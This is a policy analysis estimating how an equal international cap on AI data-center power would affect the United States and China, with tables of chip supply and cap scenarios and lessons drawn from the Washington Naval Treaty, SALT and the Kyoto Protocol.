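Chinese data centers have room for more chips than they hold. In the Horinger New Area, a reported 76 percent of racks are occupied. The most likely reason the rest are empty is a shortage of chips, since Huawei can't meet demand for its own. But the occupancy figure covers all data centers in the area, including ordinary ones that may just lack customers.

The idle data centers in the East Data, West Computing program matter less for AI because many of its western sites do general computing and storage and have few high-end AI chips, according to *China's AI compute centers*, an overview by the consultancy Sinolytics. Some western provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, reportedly subsidize up to half the electricity bill of large sites that use Chinese chips, but the subsidies don't add to the supply of chips.

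China also gets less from its chips because they are divided among dozens of AI developers. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that this left few companies with enough chips in one place to train a leading model. The Chinese government could bring the chips together if it wanted to.

A treaty's effect on China depends on whether it caps the power a site can draw or the power it actually draws. A cap on capacity would count halls with no chips in them toward China's limit. If the cap applied only to actual draw, it would leave those halls out, and China could fill them later without any visible construction.

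### Chinese chip supply in gigawatts

The estimate below converts Huawei's future chip output into power using figures from Horinger. The present buildings there need 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, or 2.9 kilowatts with 40 percent added for cooling and losses. Building 6, with the new 950DT chips, would need 5.1 kilowatts. The estimate uses 2.9 to 5.1 kilowatts for 2026 and 2028, and 1.5 to 2.9 kilowatts for 2030. The 2030 range is lower because Epoch AI assumes that a 980 will do eight times the work of a 950. One package can't draw eight times the power, so each H100-equivalent should need less.

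| Year | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Power for that year's chips | All AI chips in China at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 2.6 to 4.5 GW | 8 to 12 GW |
| 2028 | about 1 million, with Chinese HBM only | 2.9 to 5.1 GW | 14 to 23 GW |
| 2030 | 12 to 18 million, if memory expands very fast | 18 to 52 GW | 45 to 120 GW |

The last column starts from 5 GW at the end of 2025 and ignores retirements. It assumes that other Chinese designers and foreign chips add 25–50% to Huawei's supply. For the years between, it uses guesses of 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 4 million in 2029. Large H200 imports would raise the totals for 2026 and 2028 by a few gigawatts.

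Electricity statistics support the 2026 estimate. An extra 3 to 7 GW of capacity, running at 60 to 80 percent, would draw 2 to 5 GW more on average. China's internet data services drew about 3.5 GW more in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. The comparison is rough because that category doesn't measure AI data centers specifically.

The 2030 row is far less certain. Epoch AI's 12 to 18 million comes from a deliberately optimistic calculation that assumes China's HBM wafer capacity grows 18-fold in four years. If wafer capacity grew tenfold, which Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT, and the chips were as efficient as the low case assumes, China would have about 30 GW at the end of 2030. At the other extreme, 120 GW of capacity would draw about 85 GW on average, almost as much as the highest forecast for all Chinese computing that year. Until 2028, the chip shortage keeps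 China below about 25 GW on nearly any assumption. After that, the limit depends mainly on how fast its memory factories grow.

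## Working out whom an equal cap would bind

An equal cap takes more from whichever country would otherwise use more power for AI. The power a country would use without a cap, P, is the smallest of three quantities: what its chips can draw, what it can supply to them, and what it can pay for.

$$P = \min(P_{\text{chips}},\; P_{\text{supply}},\; P_{\text{money}})$$

If a treaty caps power at K, the country has to give up anything above K. Its remaining computing depends on e, the computing it gets from each gigawatt.

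$$\text{power lost} = \max(0,\; P-K) \qquad\qquad \text{computing left} = e \times \min(P,\; K)$$

A DeepSeek data center shows how the formula works. The Chinese AI company is building the roughly 1 GW site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there, about half as many as Huawei is likely to make in 2026. If each chip used as much power as Epoch AI expects chips to use in Horinger's next building, they would need about 0.4 GW with cooling. Unless DeepSeek finds other chips, a 0.5 GW limit would not constrain the site.

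### What each country would run without a cap

The table gives the assumptions for each country. They are rough central values from the wide ranges estimated earlier for American power supply and Chinese chip supply.

| Assumption | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI power at the end of 2026 | 35 GW | 10 GW |
| AI power at the end of 2028 | 60 GW | 18 GW |
| AI power at the end of 2030, slow memory growth in China | 100 GW | 30 GW |
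| AI power at the end of 2030, fast memory growth in China | 100 GW | 80 GW |
| Computing per gigawatt, in H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 340,000 |

**American power.** The 2028 figure of 60 GW assumes that electricity sets the limit, and is the midpoint of what the grid and on-site plants could supply. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Energy Connects, says that power, not chips, already determines how fast American developers can grow. American sites added about 15 GW in 2026. If chip deliveries only continued at that pace, the sites would have chips for 65 GW by the end of 2028. For 2030 the table uses Ostrovsky's projection of 100 GW, which is below the 115 GW midpoint for supply, so power would no longer be the main limit.

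Chips, rather than electricity, limit China's AI computing in every year. The 2030 projections assume that China's production capacity for high-bandwidth memory grows tenfold from the end of 2026 in the slow case and 18-fold in the fast case. China should have about 120 GW of dependable spare electricity by 2030, enough for either case.

The table assumes that both countries can pay. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site cost $35.8 billion for 946 MW of IT power, or about $27 billion per gigawatt when power for cooling and other overhead is counted. At that price, going from 35 to 60 GW in two years would cost the United States $675 billion. According to Epoch AI, five big American technology companies were on track, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow. Even so, Epoch AI's case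 study of Anthropic found that financing is unlikely to stop growth soon.

Growing to 18 GW would cost China about $215 billion at the same price. Its six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Larger technology companies or the state would therefore have to pay for much of the expansion.

**Efficiency.** Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2 lists 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,175 per megawatt of IT power. That is about 2.5 times Horinger's figure, slightly less than the 2.6 estimated earlier. The figures in the table add 40 percent for overhead at both sites and assume that the two sites are typical of their countries. *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. If 72 percent of those were in the United States and two-thirds of Nvidia's output for the rest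 of the year also went there, the country would have about 26 million by December before counting Google's and Amazon's own chips, compared with the 30 million the table implies.

The calculations also assume that the cap covers whole-facility capacity, that it counts sites by location, and that both countries obey it. They also assume that computing per gigawatt stays at its 2026 level, which is certainly wrong but separates the effect of the cap from the effect of better chips.

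### Three cap levels

The table below shows the effect of caps of 50, 20 and 5 GW. The 20 GW cap is about what the United States ran for AI at the end of 2025, and the 5 GW cap is about what China ran. Computing capacity is in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year and cap | US power lost | Chinese power lost | US computing left | Chinese computing left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2026**, no cap | 0 | 0 | 29.8 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
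| 50 GW | 0 | 0 | 29.8 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| 20 GW | 15 GW | 0 | 17.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 GW | 30 GW | 5 GW | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| **2028**, no cap | 0 | 0 | 51.0 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 50 GW | 10 GW | 0 | 42.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 20 GW | 40 GW | 0 | 17.0 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 GW | 55 GW | 13 GW | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| **2030**, slow memory growth, no cap | 0 | 0 | 85.0 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| 50 GW | 50 GW | 0 | 42.5 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
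| 20 GW | 80 GW | 10 GW | 17.0 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 GW | 95 GW | 25 GW | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| **2030**, fast memory growth, no cap | 0 | 0 | 85.0 | 27.2 | 3.1 |
| 50 GW | 50 GW | 30 GW | 42.5 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 GW | 80 GW | 60 GW | 17.0 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 GW | 95 GW | 75 GW | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

A 50 GW cap would have no effect in 2026 because it is above what either country runs. A 20 GW cap falls between the two totals, so the United States would have to shut down 15 GW while China could double its AI power without breaking the treaty. A 5 GW cap is below both totals, so both countries would have to cut. The United States would give up six times as much power as China, and 86 percent of its total compared with China's 50 percent.

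On these assumptions, an equal cap binds the United States harder than China in every year and at every level where it binds either country. The five largest planned American sites should have about 9.1 GW of IT power by 2028, according to Epoch AI's ranking. With overhead, they would use 11 to 13 GW, more than half of a 20 GW allowance.

### How a cap changes the American lead

By this estimate, the United States has almost nine times as much AI computing as China in 2026, because it uses 3.5 times as much power for AI and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each gigawatt. Once an equal cap binds both countries, they use the same amount of power, so the United States keeps only its efficiency advantage.

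An equal cap shrinks the United States' relative lead only as it falls from the American total to the Chinese one, which in 2026 means from 35 to 10 GW. Each gigawatt taken off the cap in that range lowers the ratio of American to Chinese computing by 0.25. Below 10 GW, tightening the cap reduces both countries' computing by the same percentage, so the ratio stays at 2.5. A very strict cap therefore reduces the American relative lead no more than one set at China's current level, though it leaves both countries with far less computing.

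The United States would probably lose less computing than the table suggests, because its companies would unplug their oldest machines first. Nvidia's 2026 chips provide about 1.3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, compared with 720,000 for the older stock outside China. If American sites hold 12 GW of the new chips, a 20 GW cap would leave about 21 million H100-equivalents instead of 17 million. A 43 percent cut in the country's AI power would then reduce its computing by only about a third.

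China also has some very inefficient chips it could retire. Its H20s need about 1.5 GW but provide only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Under a 5 GW cap in 2026, retiring them would achieve nearly a third of the required cut while removing only about 7 percent of China's computing.

### What shortages do to the cost

The less grid power the United States has, the less it would give up under a cap, because it would lose only the power it could otherwise have used. If it could otherwise run 60 GW in 2028, a 20 GW cap would make it give up 40 GW. If grid delays and failed on-site projects held it to 35 GW, it would give up 15 GW under the same cap and nothing under a 50 GW cap. If nearly everything went well and it could run 85 GW, it would give up 65 GW under the 20 GW cap.

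A government facing the shortage gives up less by accepting a cap, but only until the shortage ends. If it judged a long treaty by how much it would give up in 2028, it would underestimate how much it would give up in 2030, when more turbines and transformers will have arrived.

China is short of chips, not power, so it would begin to lose from a cap once its chip supply needed more power than the cap allowed. A 20 GW cap would start to bind China early in 2029 in both memory cases, if its total chip supply grows steadily after 2028. A 50 GW cap would start to bind during 2030 in the fast case and well after 2030 in the slow one.

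### Equal caps, proportional caps and freezes

A freeze is a proportional cap set at 100 percent of the power each country was using on the base date, so it stops both countries from adding power without making either shut anything down. The comparison below uses the end of 2026 as the base date and lists the American loss first.

| Design | Allowances | Lost in 2028 | Lost in 2030, slow memory growth | Lost in 2030, fast memory growth |
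|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap of 20 GW | 20 and 20 GW | 40 and 0 GW | 80 and 10 GW | 80 and 60 GW |
| Proportional cap of 50 percent | 17.5 and 5 GW | 42.5 and 13 GW | 82.5 and 25 GW | 82.5 and 75 GW |
| Freeze | 35 and 10 GW | 25 and 8 GW | 65 and 20 GW | 65 and 70 GW |

The United States gives up nearly the same amount under the equal cap and the proportional 50 percent cap. China gives up nothing in 2028 under the equal cap but 13 of its 18 GW under the proportional one. Both the proportional cap and the freeze preserve the American lead of 8.8 to 1 in computing as long as efficiency stays the same on both sides.

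A freeze prevents each country's growth, so it can restrict the faster-growing country more. In the fast case for 2030, China would lose 70 GW and the United States 65 GW, the only combination in the table where China gives up more power. China would lose 88 percent of what it would otherwise run, and the United States 65 percent.

Proportional caps need a reliable count on the base date, and nobody has one. The United States could have 30 to 40 GW at the end of 2026 and China 8 to 12 GW, so the American allowance could be 2.5 to 5 times the Chinese one. Each country would want to overstate its base. China could ask to include halls with power and cooling but no chips, and American companies could hurry to connect sites before the date. An equal cap would avoid this argument, though inspectors would still have to measure what each country runs afterward.

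### How much the assumptions matter

#### More foreign chips in China

Three million Nvidia H200s, the number CFR considered, would raise China's 2028 total from 18 GW to about 23 GW. Under a 20 GW cap, China would then lose about 3 GW, still far less than the 40 GW the US would lose.

The H200s would have more effect on how much computing power China got from its allowance. They provide about 570,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, so China could stay under the cap by keeping all of them and retiring weaker chips. It would then have about 8 million H100-equivalents instead of 6.1 million, and the American lead would fall to about 2.1 to 1. Imports on that scale look unlikely for now. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had largely conceded the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*.

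#### More on-site power in the United States

On-site power increases the capacity the United States would lose under any cap that already binds it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, and think equipment sales could pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Allowing for spare generators, that would support about 42 GW of new data centers annually, twice the growth assumed here for 2029 and 2030. If US supply reached the top of its range in 2030, about 155 GW, a 20 GW cap would reduce it by 135 GW.

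#### Different efficiency

A change in efficiency doesn't affect the gigawatts lost, only the computing that remains. The 2.5-to-1 ratio is uncertain even today. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger. If the estimate of Horinger's power is exactly right, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.5. Part of the confidence interval comes from uncertainty about the power, so the real range of the ratio is somewhat narrower.

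Comparisons of whole systems support a figure near the middle. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, according to SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the ratio at 2.3. Per unit of memory bandwidth, the Huawei system uses 1.9 times as much power by SemiAnalysis's estimate and 1.8 times by Tom's Hardware's.

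The ratio will probably rise. AI hardware gets about 40 percent more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If all American AI hardware improved that quickly for two years while China's stayed the same, the United States would get 4.9 times as much computing from each gigawatt as China, and would therefore have about five times as much in total under an equal cap that bound both countries in 2028. Epoch AI's low estimate for Horinger's next building makes this scenario more plausible than equal progress, although replacing that much American hardware in two years would be expensive.

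### Counting sites abroad

The calculation so far counts data centers by location. But American cloud companies often build abroad, while most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

Counting by owner would therefore raise the American total more. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Assuming all American owners together hold 80 percent, the country's total would rise from 35 GW by location to about 39 GW by owner. Under a 20 GW cap in 2026, the United States would then have to give up 19 GW instead of 15.

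Counting by ownership also raises problems. Outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center, and a treaty would need a rule for whose allowance such a site uses. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them, but a count by location can include the power those chips use without establishing who owns them.

Counting by owner would also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a Singaporean cloud company owns the chips, they count toward Singapore's total, and only a count by user would assign them to China. The 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may rent abroad by the end of 2027 would need roughly 3 to 5 GW, depending on the chips. Adding that to China's 18 GW in 2028 would put China just over a 20 GW cap.

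The choice matters mainly because a binding cap gives companies a reason to move abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Gulf states already offer energy and capital to attract AI developers. Suppose a 20 GW cap by location removed 40 GW of American sites in 2028 and their owners rebuilt half of that in the Gulf. American companies would still control 40 GW, and their lead over computing in China would be about 5.6 to 1 instead of 2.8 to 1. Chinese companies could expand abroad too, but they would need chips to do so. Counting by location without limiting construction elsewhere would therefore spare the United States much of the cap's effect, at least until the host countries joined the treaty.

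### When the answer could reverse

An equal cap would constrain China more than the United States only if China would otherwise use more power for AI, which is very unlikely by the end of 2028. The high estimate for China is 23 GW. Adding three million H200s and the high estimate for rented chips raises it to about 33 GW, slightly below the roughly 35 GW the United States could supply if nearly everything went badly.

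The two countries' ranges overlap by 2030. If China reached the top of its range, 120 GW, and the United States the bottom of its range, 70 GW, China would pass the United States during that year. On the central figures with fast memory growth, China ends 2030 with 80 GW and the United States with 100 GW. If each country then kept adding power at its average pace for 2029 and 2030, China would move ahead late in 2032. If China instead kept up its faster 2030 pace, it would move ahead in 2031. With slow memory growth, China adds 6 GW a year and the United States 20 GW, so the gap keeps widening.

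The answer would therefore reverse if Chinese chip output rose very sharply, most likely through faster growth in memory production. China could also use slower, more ordinary memory, as Huawei did in the Ascend 950PR. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 includes no plan to do that again, but Epoch AI notes that such plans can change and that new software methods might make slower memory more useful. Processor supply would allow it, since SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. At two dies per chip, 20 million dies would make 10 million chips, which would need about 25 GW. These chips would probably do less work per watt, so China would reach the cap sooner and with less computing capacity.

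A lack of money might stop such an expansion first. Growing from 18 to 80 GW in two years would cost nearly $1.7 trillion at Epoch AI's price for Colossus 2, which is more than three times as much per year as China invested in power plants and the grid in 2025. China could perhaps build more cheaply. The estimate for Horinger has the same cost per megawatt as Colossus 2, which suggests that Epoch AI didn't measure Chinese costs separately. Even at half the price, the fast case would need far more investment than Chinese AI companies' revenue could support.

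*Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay from AI Futures Project, also expected the balance to shift in the 2030s. It predicted that China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing export controls loosely, and in the late 2030s if enforcement became strict. It expected China to hold about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips through 2027. Epoch AI's customs data put China's share of AI computing since 2022 at about 10 percent. The two measures differ, but comparing them gives no sign that China is ahead of the essay's forecast.

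Even if China came to use more power for AI than the United States, an equal cap could take less computing away from it. If the United States would otherwise use 100 GW, a 20 GW cap would take away 68 million H100-equivalents at 2026 efficiency. China would have to use about 220 GW without a cap to lose as much.

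## How earlier treaties chose units between unequal parties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of warships, the SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions. In all three cases, governments argued for units, ratios or base years that favored them. After the two arms agreements, they built more of what the limits did not cover.

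### Washington: tons of warship

After the First World War the United States and Japan kept building large fleets, and Britain struggled to match them. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years. He also proposed fixing their capital-ship tonnage at a ratio of 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

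Delegates generally measured naval strength in tons because that was the simplest way, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994). A ship's guns, armor and speed usually corresponded to its weight. The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

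The negotiators also had to decide whether a ship's weight included its fuel. American warships had to cross the Pacific with few bases on the way, so they carried more fuel than Italian ships. Counting it would have left American designers less weight for guns and armor. The treaty therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes this as a compromise that still left an American ship weaker than an Italian one of the same official size, but by much less than if fuel had counted. Leaving cooling out of a power cap would likewise help a country with hot weather or inefficient equipment.

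#### The ratio and the islands

Japan objected to a limit of 60 percent of American strength because its navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent to win a war in the western Pacific, close to its own bases. American planners had reached a similar figure, which is why they insisted on 60, according to the historian Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The Japanese delegation also disputed the baseline, saying that the existing fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan stood at 147:100:70.5, which would have justified the ratio it wanted.

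Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 percent in return for an agreement that the three countries would not build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. American naval officers complained that they could no longer defend the Philippines. Kato also reasoned that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. This mattered because Japan could not afford a long naval race against the richer United States.

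The treaty made Britain and the United States equal gradually. It named the ships each could keep, 22 British ships totaling 580,450 tons and 18 American ships totaling 500,650 tons. The totals would converge as the two navies replaced old ships, mostly after 1931. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's practice of listing ships by name as a precedent for their draft AI agreement. Negotiators could list the largest data centers in the same way, though keeping a list of thousands of small ones would be much harder.

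#### Competition moves to cruisers

The conference failed to limit the total tonnage of smaller warships. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. Britain also wanted many cruisers to protect its long trade routes. The treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of ships.

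Navies soon built up to that size. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the treaty with creating the 10,000-ton, eight-inch cruiser. In 1927 Time counted 14 of these ships for Britain, four for Japan, three for France and two for Italy, plus two under construction in the United States. The treaty gave every navy a reason to build the largest cruiser allowed, and the ban on new battleships made cruisers more important. The treaty wasn't the only cause, since Fanning found that American officers had wanted 10,000-ton cruisers before the conference.

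The three powers disagreed about the unit again when they tried to cap cruisers at Geneva in 1927. The United States proposed a limit of around 250,000 tons, while Britain wanted 70 cruisers of a smaller type, according to Naval Gazing (2019). Seventy cruisers within 250,000 tons would have averaged about 3,600 tons each, half the size of the American Omaha class, which the US Navy already considered inadequate. The talks failed. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* reports that governments concluded technical specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise in future.

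The three powers did agree on limits for cruisers at London in 1930. They also extended the carrier limits to ships of 10,000 tons or less, which the 1922 treaty had not counted as carriers. The new definition covered carriers "whatever [their] displacement", according to the text on NavWeaps. Opponents of the limits within the Japanese navy began to challenge them openly in 1930, and naval limitation collapsed in 1936, ending the unequal ratio after about 14 years.

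A power cap would have similar gaps if it left out small sites or sites abroad. The Washington negotiators closed one gap abroad by forbidding members to sell or give warships to foreign navies. They also applied the size limits to ships that members' shipyards built for other countries.

The comparison is weaker on technical progress. The treaty capped battleship guns at 16 inches and largely limited the rebuilding of old ships to protection against aircraft and submarines, which could add at most 3,000 tons. But a simple power cap would let companies replace every chip in a building with a better one. The countries also had to sink surplus battleships, break them up or otherwise make them permanently unfit for combat, but a company that shuts down a data center to comply with a cap can keep the chips and turn them back on later.

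### SALT: launchers and what they carry

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. It counted launchers, meaning silos for land-based missiles and tubes on submarines. Satellites could see these much more easily than what was inside a missile, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the two countries verified their first limits largely from satellite images.

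The limits on land-based launchers come from *SALT II*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history. The submarine limits come from the Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972).

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, existing or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| On submarines, maximum if older launchers are retired | 710 | 950 |

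The Soviet Union could keep about 38 percent more launchers than the United States, based on the existing submarine figures. American negotiators accepted this because their missiles were more accurate and many carried several warheads that could each hit a different target. The United States also had more long-range bombers, which the agreement left out.

#### The argument over throw-weight

Soviet missiles were bigger than American ones, and Senator Henry Jackson complained that the agreement froze the United States at a 4-to-1 disadvantage in throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, replied in his *Backchannel Message* from Moscow to his deputy that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned". He argued that the Soviet lead would have grown without a deal, and that the limit on submarines held the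 Soviets to about 25 fewer than they could have built.

The limits constrained the Soviet Union but not the United States. William Van Cleave, a defense analyst, objected to this reasoning in Senate testimony that July (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). He said it compared the agreement with a presumed future and ignored the forces each side had when the talks began.

The earlier estimates of American and Chinese losses under a power cap also compare the cap with no agreement. That comparison depends on forecasts, and each side can choose forecasts that suit it. An American official who wanted to make American losses under a 20 GW cap look small could assume long delays in connecting data centers to the grid. A Chinese official who wanted credit for accepting the same cap could assume that memory production will grow very fast.

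The agreement also allowed both countries to modernize. Silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but the two sides never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". By 1974 the Soviet Union was testing two missiles with twice the throw-weight of the one they would replace, according to a CIA briefing in the Pentagon history. The United States kept adding warheads to its missiles. Both forces became more powerful while the number of launchers stayed within the limits, much as a data center's computing can grow under a fixed power cap.

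#### Equal totals

Congress approved the agreement in September 1972 through *Public Law 92-448*, which endorsed the "principle of equality" between the United States and the Soviet Union. In an amendment, Jackson asked that no later treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

American officials then had to decide what should be equal. Kissinger listed several possibilities, including equal ability to strike first, equal ability to strike back and equal numbers of launchers and warheads. The Pentagon wanted to limit throw-weight, where the Soviets led. Kissinger's staff put more emphasis on limiting missiles with multiple warheads, which the Soviet Union was only beginning to test. In 1973 two of his aides complained that the options in one joint paper would require little or no American sacrifice but would make the Soviets stop at least one new missile program. The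 Soviets likewise proposed a ban on new submarine missiles that would have stopped the American Trident.

In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered limits of 2,400 launchers for his country and 2,200 for the United States. The difference was meant to compensate for British and French submarines. Kissinger didn't think the extra 200 would give the Soviets a meaningful advantage, and American plans called for only 1,976 launchers. Yet he advised President Ford to insist on equal numbers because a lower American limit would be hard to defend at home. A month later, at Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 launchers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads.

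The United States had therefore bargained for 424 launchers that it had no plans to build. The limit did restrain the Soviet Union. Ford said that, by every American intelligence estimate, Soviet forces would have exceeded the limit without the agreement. The deal left throw-weight unlimited. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, who had argued hardest for limiting it, accepted the deal partly because the United States kept the right to build bigger missiles too.

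The next dispute was over weapons that the Vladivostok deal had not settled. The United States was developing cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that a bomber could carry in large numbers. The Soviet ambassador complained in 1975 that these would give the Americans "11,000 free warheads". American officials wanted to count a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, which the Soviets said was not meant for intercontinental missions. The two countries signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

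Even a treaty that counted warheads could leave some out. START I, signed in 1991, limited each country to 6,000 "accountable" warheads but excluded many of the weapons on bombers. *Nuclear Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report, says the United States could deploy around 7,100 warheads under that limit.

#### Trading quantity for quality

Following the example of SALT I, a treaty could compensate a country with less efficient chips by allowing it more megawatts. At the 2026 ratio of 2.5 to 1, a 20 GW American cap would allow as much computing as a 50 GW Chinese cap. But China would probably have chips for only 18 GW in 2028, so the extra 30 GW would be of no use to it that year. Negotiators would also need to revise the ratio regularly, because American chips are improving faster.

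In the SALT talks, the Soviets had more launchers and the Americans had better missiles, so each had a lead that the other wanted to limit. In AI, by contrast, the United States currently leads in both the power its data centers use and the computing they get from it.

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but estimates of a data center's power can be off by 40 percent or more. A power cap would also have a commercial cost that limits on launchers never had, because a data center earns money every day it runs.

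### Kyoto: allowances above actual emissions

The Kyoto Protocol is the closest match to a cap with slack. It required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Each country received one allowance, called an assigned amount unit, for every metric ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent that it could emit over those five years.

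Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions at the 1990 level. That was an easy target, because the Soviet economy had collapsed after 1990 and taken emissions down with it. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, estimated the result in six economic scenarios. The two countries had emitted 828 million tons of carbon from fossil fuels in 1990, and in the central scenario they would emit about 3,023 million tons over the five years:

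$$5 \times 828 - 3{,}023 = 1{,}117 \text{ million tons of slack}$$

That was 27 percent of their combined allowance. In the scenario with fast growth and heavy coal use, the slack was only 12 million tons. Critics called these unused allowances "hot air" because nobody had cut emissions to earn them.

Other countries got easier targets by choosing a different base year. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania used years before 1990, when their emissions were 15 to 17 percent higher than in 1990. Poland promised a 6 percent cut from its 1988 level, but its emissions were already about 20 percent below that level when governments set the targets in 1997, according to Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*. A proportional power cap would give countries the same incentive to push for a favorable base date.

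#### What trading changed

Hot air could directly harm the climate only because the protocol let countries sell unused allowances to others that exceeded their targets. Japan or Canada could emit an extra ton by buying an allowance for a ton that Russia would never have emitted. Without trading, Russia would have emitted less than its limit, and every other country would still have had to meet its own. Victor and colleagues valued the Russian and Ukrainian surplus at $22 billion to $170 billion in their central scenario, depending on the price of an allowance.

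The United States, which had been expected to be a major buyer, then withdrew from the protocol. *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, a modeling study, found that the remaining countries could meet their combined target without the United States. It projected that the price of allowances would fall substantially, though Russia and Ukraine might be able to push it back up by acting as the dominant sellers.

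Victor and colleagues had predicted that Russia and Ukraine would sell their surplus instead of saving it, because negotiators would take away an unused windfall in the next round. Much of it went unsold. About 13 billion allowances were left at the end of 2012, mostly in former Soviet bloc countries, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto’s Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)*. This is far more than the forecast surplus, but the forecast covered only Russia and Ukraine and only one gas. Russia, Ukraine and Poland insisted on keeping their allowances.

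At a 2012 conference in Doha, governments restricted new allowances so that countries could not build up another surplus. Several likely buyers also promised not to buy the existing surplus (Carbon Market Watch, 2013). Russia did not join the second round of targets, so it could not sell to the countries that did. But Carbon Market Watch warned in *Empty targets* (2019) that old Kyoto credits might still be used under the Paris Agreement.

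Negotiators of a power treaty would have to decide whether countries could trade allowances. Under an equal cap of 20 GW in 2026, China would use about 10 GW and have 10 GW to spare. If it sold all of that to the United States, American data centers could use 30 GW instead of 20, raising the two countries' total from 30 to 40 GW. The American lead in computing would grow from 5:1 to 7.5:1. At the rough chip prices used earlier, leaving 10 GW of chips idle costs their owners about $60 billion a year, so they could afford to pay a lot for the allowances. A ban on trading would keep the total lower, but China would earn nothing from its unused allowance.

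Slack under a power cap would also worry a rival more than slack under Kyoto did. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so other countries had little reason to fear Russia's unused allowances unless somebody used them. Under a power cap, China would be allowed to expand quickly into its unused megawatts once it had the chips. In Kyoto's central scenario, Russia and Ukraine would not have used up their slack until 2040 if their limits had stayed at the 1990 level. China could use up its slack under a 20 GW cap by early 2029.

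## What each government says, and what it would want from a cap

A search up to early December 2026 found no public proposal for a power cap from either government. Officials in both countries have talked about AI risk, chips and who should lead. What each government would want from a limit in megawatts has to be inferred from its interests.

### The September call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, the head of Anthropic called on all AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

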